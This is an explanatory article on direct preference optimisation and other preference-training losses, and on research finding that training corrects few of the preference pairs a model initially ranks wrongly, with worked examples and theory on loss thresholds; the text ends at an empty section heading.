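# Easy and hard preference pairs: which human comparisons language models fail to learn, and how many training corrects

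## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the meanings of "hard"

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chat model. Developers take a language model that can already answer questions and train it further on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response marked as better (the chosen response) and a response marked as worse (the rejected response). The aim is to make responses like the chosen ones more probable.

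A preference pair is easy if, before preference training begins, the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and hard if it gives the rejected response the higher probability. Training is meant to correct the order in hard pairs, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that a widely used method had corrected under 10% of them in a small model by the time it began to overfit.

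### From a base model to a preference pair

A freshly pretrained model does little more than continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reply in the expected format. Developers show it prompts with good answers and raise the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the fixed starting point against which preference training measures change.

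*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the original recipe, in which developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and ask a person to pick one. One of the paper's own datasets, the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless set, departs from this recipe. It holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large model and a label for the one a human preferred. No matching SFT model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses. A pair can therefore contain responses that the resulting reference model would almost never generate.

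The label need not come from a person either. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that most modern training of this kind uses labels from a strong language model. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, drew on work that emphasizes a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses, with the chosen one from a model such as Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

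To say which response a model ranks higher, one needs the probability of a whole response. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response; adding their logarithms gives its log-probability, which is easier to handle. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

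Length strongly affects this sum, because each additional token can only lower it. If every token has a probability of one half, a 100-token response has a log-probability of about −69 and a 200-token response about −139. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the chosen response is usually longer than the rejected one, so some pairs may be hard simply because the better response is longer. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this effect, but chat models do not generate text from length-averaged probabilities, and Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how one would.

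When Chen and colleagues applied SFT on the chosen responses to several pretrained models, the share of correctly ranked pairs did not rise significantly. They did not find this surprising, because SFT trains the model on good answers but gives it no information about how the chosen response compares with the rejected one.

### Two training routes

Preference training supplies that comparison, and its standard forms rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

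P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model, adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Then the policy, the model in training, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant, beta, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among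 answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method they introduced, pursues the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / beta)

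Solving this for the reward gives beta times the change in the response's log-probability since the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so this awkward term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. For one pair:

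**loss = −log σ( beta × (policy margin − reference margin) )**

The policy margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response under the current policy. The reference margin is the same difference under the reference model. It stays fixed during training, so developers can compute it once and store it. Subtracting the reference margin from the policy margin gives the relative margin, which measures how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen response since training began. The sigmoid turns the scaled relative margin into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is near 1. The calculation takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture, and three of them are subtractions.

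Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given loss. At a beta of 0.1, a relative margin of 10 brings the probability inside the logarithm to 73%. At a beta of 0.01, that takes a relative margin of 100. A large beta therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, because small shifts already lower the loss and larger ones gain little.

### One easy pair and one hard pair

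Take two pairs with invented log-probabilities and a beta of 0.1.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, reference model | −40 | −52 |
| Rejected response, reference model | −46 | −45 |
| Reference margin | +6 | −7 |
| Policy margin at the start | +6 | −7 |
| Relative margin at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Policy margin after a gain of 5 | +11 | −2 |
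| Loss after a gain of 5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its margin equals the reference margin in both pairs and the relative margin is zero. The sigmoid of zero is one half, so every pair starts with a loss of minus the logarithm of one half, which is log 2 or about 0.693, regardless of its reference margin or the value of beta.

The training signal also starts out equally strong for both pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by σ(−beta × relative margin), which they describe as a higher weight where the reward estimate is wrong. That estimate is the implicit reward, beta × (change in log-probability since the reference model). It is zero for every response at the first step, so both pairs get a weight of one half, and the hard pair gets no extra weight for being in the wrong order.

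If training now adds 5 to the relative margin of each pair, both losses fall to 0.474. The policy still gives the hard pair's rejected response the higher probability, and will until the gain passes 7. As Lambert points out, the loss can also fall without the chosen response becoming more likely, if both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses it faster.

Several other losses recur in the research on hard pairs:

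- IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the relative margin towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting much like beta.
- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and asks the chosen response to lead by a target margin.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe it, needs only a "good" or "bad" label on single responses and weighs the two kinds unequally, after the finding in psychology that losses count for more than gains.
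- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also works without a reference model, adding to the ordinary SFT loss a term that raises the odds of the chosen response relative to those of the rejected one.

IPO, like DPO, measures how far the model's margin has moved from the reference model's. SimPO and ORPO leave the reference margin out of the loss, so comparing them with DPO and IPO can help test whether that margin keeps models from learning hard pairs.

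DPO is no longer the main method at the largest laboratories, but it is still in use. Lambert lists SmolLM 3 (July 2025), Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) among the models trained with it, though Nvidia combined it with another loss. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models.

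### Four meanings of "hard"

Papers on preference data use "hard" or "difficult" to describe at least four different properties of a pair, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to another.

A pair can be hard in the sense that **the reference model ranks it wrongly**, which means it has a negative reference margin, as in the table above. This is the meaning that matters for counting corrections, since training can correct only an order that was wrong at the start, and the words "easy" and "hard" are best kept for it. Suppose a prompt asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The chosen response explains it properly in 150 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6 each, or −90 in total. The rejected response, "Because they get cold", has six tokens at −2 each, or −12 in total. The reference margin is −78, so the pair is very hard, even though hardly any rater would hesitate over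 it and any competent judge would score the two responses far apart.

**Small quality gap.** A pair is hard in this sense when a reward model or a strong language model gives both responses nearly the same score. For example, two summaries of the same forum post might differ in one clause and score 8.0 and 7.9 out of 10. If the reference model gives the better summary a log-probability of −60 and the other −63, the pair has a small quality gap but is also easy, because the reference model already favors the better summary.

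**Disputed by raters.** A pair is hard in this sense when the share of people who prefer the chosen response is near one half. Rafailov and colleagues collected repeated human judgements on two sets of summary comparisons. Raters agreed with each other 65% of the time when comparing DPO summaries with the best RLHF summaries, and 87% of the time when one side was much worse; random choices would give 50%. Few preference datasets allow this check, because the great majority either used a single rater or released only the combined judgement, as Chen and colleagues observed in 2024.

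A pair that raters disagree on can still be easy. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation: a blunt one telling them to practise and stop overthinking, and a warmer, longer one. Suppose 11 of 20 raters choose the blunt reply. If the reference model also gives it the higher probability, perhaps only because it is short, the model already ranks the pair correctly, so training doesn't need to fix it.

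Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small gap in reward and a divided vote always occur together, because the gap determines how the vote splits. Real raters break the model's assumptions. For example, Raheja and Pochhi note that preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and that different annotators want different things. If half the raters care greatly about brevity and the other half about warmth, the vote splits evenly even though no rater finds the two replies close.

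*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a pair as hard if the model learns it late or has a high validation loss on it. A pair's learned step is the earliest step after which beta times the relative margin stays above 0.4, measured on pairs left out of training. Tracking this step takes a lot of compute, so the paper also uses a proxy, the pair's loss under a model trained with DPO on the other half of the data, averaged over three random splits. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.93 in each of four models.

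The order of learning on 300 test pairs also stayed much the same across 40 runs, covering four models with ten training subsets each. This is decent evidence that the measure reflects something about the pairs and not just chance variation in one run.

The quality gap between the two responses is not the main thing that makes a pair difficult. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss and compared the score gaps given by GPT-4 and by a reward model. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and score gaps that favoured the rejected response, but the groups overlapped too much for either length or score gap to indicate difficulty reliably. One of their examples asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the right total, while the rejected one miscopies both numbers and gets a wrong total. The label is clearly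 correct, yet the pair sits near the 60th percentile of validation loss for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, around the point where adding more difficult pairs began to make the trained model worse.

Late learning also differs from wrong ranking, because the learned step depends on the relative margin, not on which response the policy ranks higher. Gao and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.01, at which the threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a relative margin of 40. A pair with a reference margin of −60 whose relative margin soon rises to 45 and stays there counts as learned early, even though the policy still ranks it wrongly by 15. If a pair has a reference margin of +20 and its relative margin reaches 40 only at the end of the run, it counts as difficult, though the policy may have ranked its responses correctly throughout.

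## How corrections are counted, and how many have been found

A pair is either easy or hard before training, and the policy ranks it either correctly or wrongly afterward, which gives four outcomes. For example, if a developer trains a model on 500 easy pairs and 500 hard ones, and training corrects 10% of the hard pairs but loses 5% of the easy ones, the trained model ranks 50 hard pairs correctly and 25 easy pairs wrongly.

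| | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before (easy) | 475 retained | 25 lost | 500 |
| Wrong before (hard) | 50 corrected | 450 still wrong | 500 |
| Total | 525 | 475 | 1,000 |

The correction rate, the share of hard pairs that end up in the right order, is 10%. The retention rate, the share of easy pairs that stay in the right order, is 95%. Ranking accuracy, the share of all pairs in the right order, rises from 50% to 52.5%. One identity links them:

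**accuracy after = accuracy before × retention rate + (1 − accuracy before) × correction rate**

Here that is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525.

The identity can't be used to work out the numbers of corrections and losses from accuracy alone. A method that corrected 25% of the hard pairs and lost 20% of the easy ones would also finish at 52.5%, and so would one that corrected 5% and lost none. Accuracy before and after training gives only the minimum number of corrections. In this example, a net gain of 25 pairs needs at least 25 corrections, or 5% of the hard pairs. If accuracy stays flat or falls, the minimum is zero.

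The change in accuracy also depends on the starting mix of easy and hard pairs. With 800 easy pairs and 200 hard ones, the same two rates produce 760 retained and 20 corrected pairs, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The same method now looks harmful because there are more easy pairs to lose and fewer hard ones to correct.

### Ranking accuracy and implicit-reward accuracy

Counting corrections requires an agreed test for whether a model ranks a pair correctly. Two tests are in common use, and they can give different results for the same pair.

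The hard pair in the previous section's worked example ended with a policy margin of −2 and a relative margin of +5. It still counts as wrong by ranking accuracy, which depends on the policy margin, but counts as right by implicit-reward accuracy, which depends on the relative margin. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If an easy pair's policy margin falls from +6 to +1, the policy still ranks the pair correctly, but the relative margin is −5, so the pair counts as wrong by implicit-reward accuracy.

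In principle, the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose every hard pair among the 1,000 has a reference margin of −7 or lower, and training adds 5 to the margin of every pair. Implicit-reward accuracy is then 100%, while ranking accuracy is still 50% and the correction rate is zero.

Implicit-reward accuracy also has no useful starting value. Every relative margin is zero before training, so no pair is right or wrong yet, and the four-way table can't be filled in.

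Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because a chat model generates text from the policy's own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference model's. Implicit-reward accuracy is a sensible measure for a trained model used to judge other models' answers, but a poor guide to corrections. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, uses DPO models as judges in this way. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, cite the SimPO paper for the finding that, after DPO, the two measures put the answers in the same order for only about half of pairs.

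One paper shows how the two measures can get mixed. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that plans video ads for TikTok. A language model selects editing strategies for a product, then writes detailed instructions for making the video. To collect preference pairs, the team had the model produce 12 candidates for the same product and showed the finished videos to users. The candidate with the highest click-through rate became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. The team then trained the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, with DPO plus a small SFT term.

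On 5,000 held-out pairs for each stage, Bu and colleagues' accuracy figures rose from 49.72% to 56.48% for strategy selection and from 50.64% to 58.34% for the written instructions, with the average rising from 50.18% to 57.41%. But the "before" figures are ranking accuracies, computed from the SFT model's log-probabilities, while the "after" figures are implicit-reward accuracies. They give both formulas in an appendix and explain that the SFT model has no implicit reward of its own.

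If DPO had shifted the margins at random, about half the relative margins would be positive. The actual share was 57.41%, so the model learned something about which candidates attract clicks. However, the gain of 7 points is not a gain in ranking accuracy, and it doesn't set a minimum for the correction rate. In principle, the policy could have reached 57.41% without correcting a single pair. Scoring the DPO model by its log-probabilities as well would show how many pairs it corrected.

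### Length, choice of pairs and stopping point

Ranking accuracy can compare either the sum or the average of each response's token log-probabilities, and the choice can change whether a pair counts as hard. Suppose a chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a rejected one has 60 tokens with an average of −0.7. The sums are −50 and −42, so the rejected response ranks higher by 8 and the pair is hard. The chosen response has the higher average, so on that measure the pair is easy and there is nothing to correct.

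Sums and averages often disagree in real data. Chen and colleagues scored Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on the training split of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a set of Reddit replies whose preference labels come from upvotes and posting times. The model ranked 35.1% of pairs correctly with sums and 58.1% with averages. So about 65% of the pairs are hard when measured by sums and 42% when measured by averages, for the same model and data.

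The choice is especially awkward for SimPO, which trains on averages. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, define ranking accuracy by the plain likelihood of each response and say that, for the vast majority of DPO-style methods, the score inside the method's own loss has the same sign as the difference in likelihood. This is true of DPO, whose loss uses the sums, but not of SimPO, as the pair with 100 and 60 tokens shows. A SimPO model's ranking accuracy can therefore be much higher by its own score than by plain likelihood.

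The count also depends on whether the pairs were used in training. A count on training pairs measures whether the model has fitted what it was shown, and may include memorised answers, while a count on held-out pairs measures whether the preference carries over to new cases. Failure on training pairs is more striking because the model has already seen the answers.

Training and test splits can differ in difficulty to begin with, so a difference in accuracy between them does not by itself show memorisation. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before SHP existed, ranks 56.9% of SHP's training pairs correctly on length-averaged scores, but 40.6% of its test pairs. Deng and colleagues report that their DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model scored 64.7% on pairs like those in training and 76.2% on pairs with prompts from a different distribution. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the higher score on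 unfamiliar prompts, so those pairs were probably easier from the start.

Finally, the answer depends on when training stops. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, provides an example, though it measures how often a model predicts a person's verdict (A, B or a tie), not which response it assigns a higher probability. The paper reports Qwen3-8B's accuracy on held-out comparisons before DPO and after each of five epochs (full passes through the training data). In one of its two conditions, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 46.6% after one epoch, 54.4% after two and 55.8% after three, then stayed about level. The measured gain would therefore be about 10 points if training stopped after one epoch and 19 if it stopped after three.

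### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues first tested 14 models that others had already trained and released, from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 7B of early 2024. They scored the models on random samples of 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Outside one dataset, the highest figure was 60.3%, for the chat version of Gemma on SHP's training split with length-averaged scores.

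The exception was Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a machine-generated dataset. The models ranked between 66% and 80% of its pairs correctly by summed log-probability, and most ranked more than 90% correctly by average log-probability. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

Two of the six datasets need separate treatment because they offer more than two responses per prompt. For UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates four responses from different models, Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four in the right order. The models did this for 1.2% to 1.8% of prompts using summed scores and 2.1% to 3.5% using averages. Both ranges are below chance, since four responses have 24 possible orders and random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time. These percentages cannot be compared with figures for pairs.

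Chen and colleagues also tested both the starting model and the preference-tuned version in several families of released models, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The table gives ranking accuracy based on summed log-probabilities. AlpacaFarm is a set of comparisons with several human votes per pair, and its figures exclude ties.

| Starting model → tuned model | HH-RLHF, training split | SHP, training split | AlpacaFarm | Synthetic Instruct |
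|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 46.3% → 46.2% | 35.3% → 35.3% | 41.9% → 42.1% | 77.8% → 77.7% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT → Zephyr 7B DPO | 46.2% → 46.5% | 35.3% → 35.2% | 41.5% → 42.1% | 78.9% → 79.6% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.3% → 46.3% | 35.1% → 35.4% | 42.1% → 40.2% | 77.9% → 75.4% |
| Gemma 7B → Gemma 7B IT | 46.6% → 47.0% | 35.5% → 35.9% | 40.4% → 39.1% | 76.9% → 76.5% |

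Almost none of the accuracies change much. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone shifts an accuracy by about 1.6 points, so most of these changes could be noise. On AlpacaFarm, the accuracies of the four tuned models are far below their theoretical maximum.

This is weaker evidence about corrections than it seems. By the identity, accuracy stays the same whether a model corrected no pairs and lost none or corrected 100 and lost 100 others. The developers also mostly trained these models on datasets that are not in the table. Zephyr's preference data, for example, came from UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the models have no documented training data, so outsiders can't tell which of the pairs they had seen. In the Llama and Gemma rows, the starting model is the pretrained one, so the change in accuracy includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

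On the HH-RLHF training split, all 14 models scored between 46.0% and 47.0% on summed log-probabilities, from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter model released five years later. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to score so similarly if the score measured how well they recognise the better response. The most likely explanation is that most chosen responses are longer, which lowers their summed log-probabilities in every model. Averaging the log-probabilities instead raises the scores to between 52.6% and 55.6%. If this explanation is right, many of the hard pairs in HH-RLHF are hard because the chosen response is longer, and the correction rate on this dataset partly measures how often training overcomes a difference in length.

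### The tracked runs behind the 10% figure

Counting corrections directly requires following individual pairs through training. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B (an open research model from 2023) and Llama 2 7B. They trained each model with three random seeds on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

The team searched over learning rates and batch sizes using one seed per model, with half of the test set as validation data. They tried betas of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.1 for Llama 2. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs, and Llama 2 for only one because of the cost of computing.

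They then drew 1,000 pairs at random from the training set and sorted them at each step into the four groups in the table at the start of this section. In the Pythia run that the paper details, the loss fell and the relative margin grew steadily in every group except the easy pairs that the model had started to get wrong. Yet at the step with the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the hard pairs. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

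Correcting fewer than 10% of the hard pairs changes overall accuracy very little. Untuned Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly, and supervised fine-tuning barely alters such figures, so about 530 of the 1,000 pairs were probably hard. Training therefore corrected at most about 53 pairs. Even if the model still ranked every easy pair correctly, its ranking accuracy at that step could not have been much above 52%.

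The sample of about 530 hard pairs is large enough that a rate of 10% has a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points. It is less certain whether the result holds for other models, datasets and settings.

Chen and colleagues say they reproduced their main results on all three models with three seeds each. However, they show the other eight runs as charts without stating a correction rate for GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B, and they give no numerical retention rate for any model. The "under 10%" correction rate therefore comes from one 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset in 2024, and the results from the other two models broadly agree with it. They acknowledge that they used only one dataset, but expect from their theory that the result would hold elsewhere.

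They also plotted each of the 1,000 pairs by its reference margin and its loss at the best checkpoint. Most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly had already been ranked correctly by the reference model.

Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, when the model had seen each pair once. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after that point, while validation loss was getting worse. DPO could therefore correct many more of these pairs than 10% if it ran long enough, but the model would overfit. Chen and colleagues counted the late corrections on training pairs, so these may largely reflect memorisation.

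Counting corrections at the lowest validation loss is a reasonable way to measure what DPO does in practice, because developers commonly stop after about one epoch. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, trained all their models for a single epoch. The choice can fairly be criticized as a measure of what DPO is able to do. The loss can fall without any pair changing order, so there is no reason its lowest point should coincide with the most corrections.

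Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *FocalPO* (2025), which proposes a loss that concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly, cites work from 2024 as showing that DPO "cannot learn to correct" wrongly ranked pairs. The runs by Chen and colleagues support the narrower claim that DPO corrected few such pairs before it began to overfit.

### Accuracy figures from 2025 and 2026

Yuan and colleagues, using a different method, provide the clearest recent evidence that many pairs remain in the wrong order after training. They scored three versions of Llama 3 8B on the training split of UltraFeedback: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after further training with SimPO. The split holds about 61,000 pairs when reduced to two responses per prompt.

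The SimPO model still ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly, or some 27,000 pairs, and the two earlier versions did worse. SimPO made these errors even though its loss has no reference margin, so the reference model's preferences cannot be limiting its training in the way they may limit DPO's.

However, Yuan and colleagues used summed log-probabilities to rank the pairs, whereas SimPO trains on length-averaged ones. Some of the 27,000 pairs may be in the right order on the score SimPO optimised, and count as wrong only because the chosen response is longer. The 45% is still a valid measure of ranking accuracy, but not of how well SimPO achieved its own objective.

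The 45% of pairs that the model misranks after SimPO includes easy pairs that it ranked correctly before, as well as hard pairs that training never corrected, so 45% is not a failure rate for corrections. If, for illustration, the fine-tuned model had ranked exactly half the pairs correctly before SimPO, reaching 55% would require correcting at least 10% of the hard pairs. The true share could be far higher if SimPO also caused the model to misrank many easy pairs.

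In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, using a beta of 0.01, and measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. Final accuracy was 55.9% with standard DPO, 56.3% with an added supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response, and 60.4% with their own modified loss, one of several designed to correct more pairs.

They also tracked the average policy margin on the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. This is close to a measure of corrections, but the average can rise a great deal without any pair being corrected. If two of these pairs have margins of −1 and −100, and training moves the second to −20, the average rises from −50.5 to −10.5 but the model still ranks both pairs wrongly. The correction rate would have been the share of these pairs with a positive margin.

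Deng and colleagues report higher accuracies for DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback pairs like those in training:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned from the base model | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned from the base model | 64.7% | 78.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2% | 84.5% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues. If SimPO's figures come from its length-averaged score, part of its lead over DPO comes from how accuracy is measured. Without each model's accuracy before training, it is also unclear how many pairs training corrected. Even a model that ranks 84.5% of pairs correctly after training may have ranked most of them correctly from the start.

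The lower two rows bear on whether models correct more pairs when the responses are their own. Deng and colleagues had each Instruct model write five responses to every prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. DPO finished about 13 to 15 points higher in this setting than in the other. But the starting model and the source of the labels also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to using the model's own responses.

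The same paper also gives scores on RM-Bench, a test of how well models distinguish good answers from bad ones. The DPO version of the Llama 3 8B base model scored 91.6% on "easy" items and 15.0% on "hard" ones, where the better answer has the worse style. These scores are not correction rates, because the reference model may have ranked a hard item correctly or incorrectly.

### Which methods have a correction rate

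The table below lists the results for particular training methods. "Chart only" means the paper plots the quantity but gives no percentage in the text.

| Source | Method | Model | Pairs | Measure | Accuracy after | Correction rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DPO | Pythia 2.8B | HH-RLHF, training | Ranking, summed | Chart only | Under 10% | Chart only |
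| Chen and colleagues | DPO | GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF, training | Ranking, summed | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only |
| Yuan and colleagues | DPO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback, held-out | Ranking, summed | 55.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | DPO plus SFT term | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback, held-out | Ranking, summed | 56.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | SimPO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback, training | Ranking, summed | About 55% | Not reported | Not reported |
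| Deng and colleagues | DPO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback, in-distribution | Ranking | 64.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deng and colleagues | SimPO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback, in-distribution | Ranking | 78.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deng and colleagues | DPO on the model's own responses | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback, in-distribution | Ranking | 79.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
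| Bu and colleagues | DPO plus SFT term | Qwen3-VL-8B | Advertising plans, held-out | Implicit reward | 57.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| None of the above | IPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO, iterative DPO | – | – | – | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Only one cell gives a numerical correction rate. The last row marks a gap in these sources, and other papers may have published more.

For some methods, the missing count would have been easy to produce. Deng and colleagues also trained models with IPO and KTO, but they compare accuracy on UltraFeedback only for DPO, SimPO and their own method. For IPO and KTO they report win rates, which compare generated answers. Yuan and colleagues also include KTO in their win-rate comparison, and they deliberately leave out reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that iterative or on-policy versions of DPO,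 which collect new responses from the model as it trains, might do better on hard pairs, but they did not test this.

Corrections can also be counted after reinforcement learning, because any model that assigns probabilities to text can be scored on a fixed set of pairs before and after training. Bu and colleagues followed DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They then switched to win rates on the grounds that GRPO yields no implicit reward, but ranking accuracy can be measured without one.

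The count is also out of date. The models that Chen and colleagues tracked date from 2019 to 2023, and most of the later accuracies come from Llama 3 8B, released in 2024. The two results here on 2025 models, Qwen3-8B in *LLMAdBench* and Qwen3-VL-8B in the TikTok system, rely on label prediction and implicit reward, neither of which reveals corrections. Repeating the count would take little extra computation, because DPO already computes the policy margin and the reference margin of every training pair to calculate its loss. Recording the sign of each margin at the start and end of a run would be enough to fill in all four cells for the training data.

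## What theory says it takes to correct one pair

To correct a hard pair, training must raise the relative margin by more than the lead that the reference model gives the rejected response. Chen and colleagues expressed this requirement as a threshold that the DPO loss on a pair must fall below before the policy ranks the pair correctly. The same algebra explains why the training signal on a hard pair weakens as the margin grows, and why even a perfectly trained policy would rank some pairs incorrectly.

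### The loss at which the order changes

Let c be the reference margin with its sign reversed, so that hard pairs have a positive c. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if

**loss ≤ −log σ(beta × c)**

The proof is short. The relative margin equals the policy margin plus c. When the policy gives both responses the same probability, the policy margin is zero, the relative margin is c, and the loss is exactly −log σ(beta × c). Since the loss always falls as the relative margin grows, a lower loss means that the chosen response is ahead and a higher loss means that it is behind. (The paper counts a tie as correct.)

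Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. At a beta of 0.1, the thresholds are:

| c | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Fall from the starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 55% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can make correction virtually impossible. That is too strong when c is 1, because correcting the pair then takes only a small drop in loss. It is fairer when c is 30, and c can be that large even when the differences look mild token by token. If two 300-token responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, so that each token of the chosen one is about 10% less likely, c is 30.

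The threshold is also why the loss can fall steadily while training corrects few pairs, as in the run with a correction rate under 10%. Suppose training brought every pair to a loss of 0.55 at a beta of 0.1. Every relative margin would be about 3.1, and the policy would have corrected only the hard pairs with a c of 3.1 or less.

The policy can still rank an easy pair correctly after its loss on that pair rises, as long as the loss stays below the threshold. For a pair with a reference margin of +6, the threshold is 1.037, well above the starting loss.

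Loss thresholds are not comparable across betas. A pair with a c of 30 needs a relative margin of 30 whatever the beta. That margin corresponds to a loss of 0.049 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.554 at a beta of 0.01, so the threshold looks far easier to meet at the lower beta.

The theorem is an identity that holds for any policy at any point in training, so plotting real pairs against the threshold, as Chen and colleagues did, can't confirm or refute it. The plot can only show how many pairs reach the threshold.

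IPO has a stricter limit. Its loss pulls the relative margin towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), so at zero loss the policy margin equals the reference margin plus that target. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference margin is below −1/(2τ), zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking. With a target of 10, a pair with a reference margin of −7 ends at +3, in the right order, while a pair at −20 ends at −10, still in the wrong order. If the second pair's margin rose above −10, the loss would push it back down.

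For pairs above the limit, the paper gives a loss threshold of (reference margin + target)², below which the ranking is guaranteed to be correct. For the pair at −7, the threshold is 3², or 9, compared with a starting loss of 100. Unlike with the DPO threshold, a correctly ranked pair can still have a loss above this one, because IPO also penalises overshooting the target. For example, a policy margin of +8 on the same pair ranks it correctly but gives a loss of 25.

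### Why the push weakens on the way

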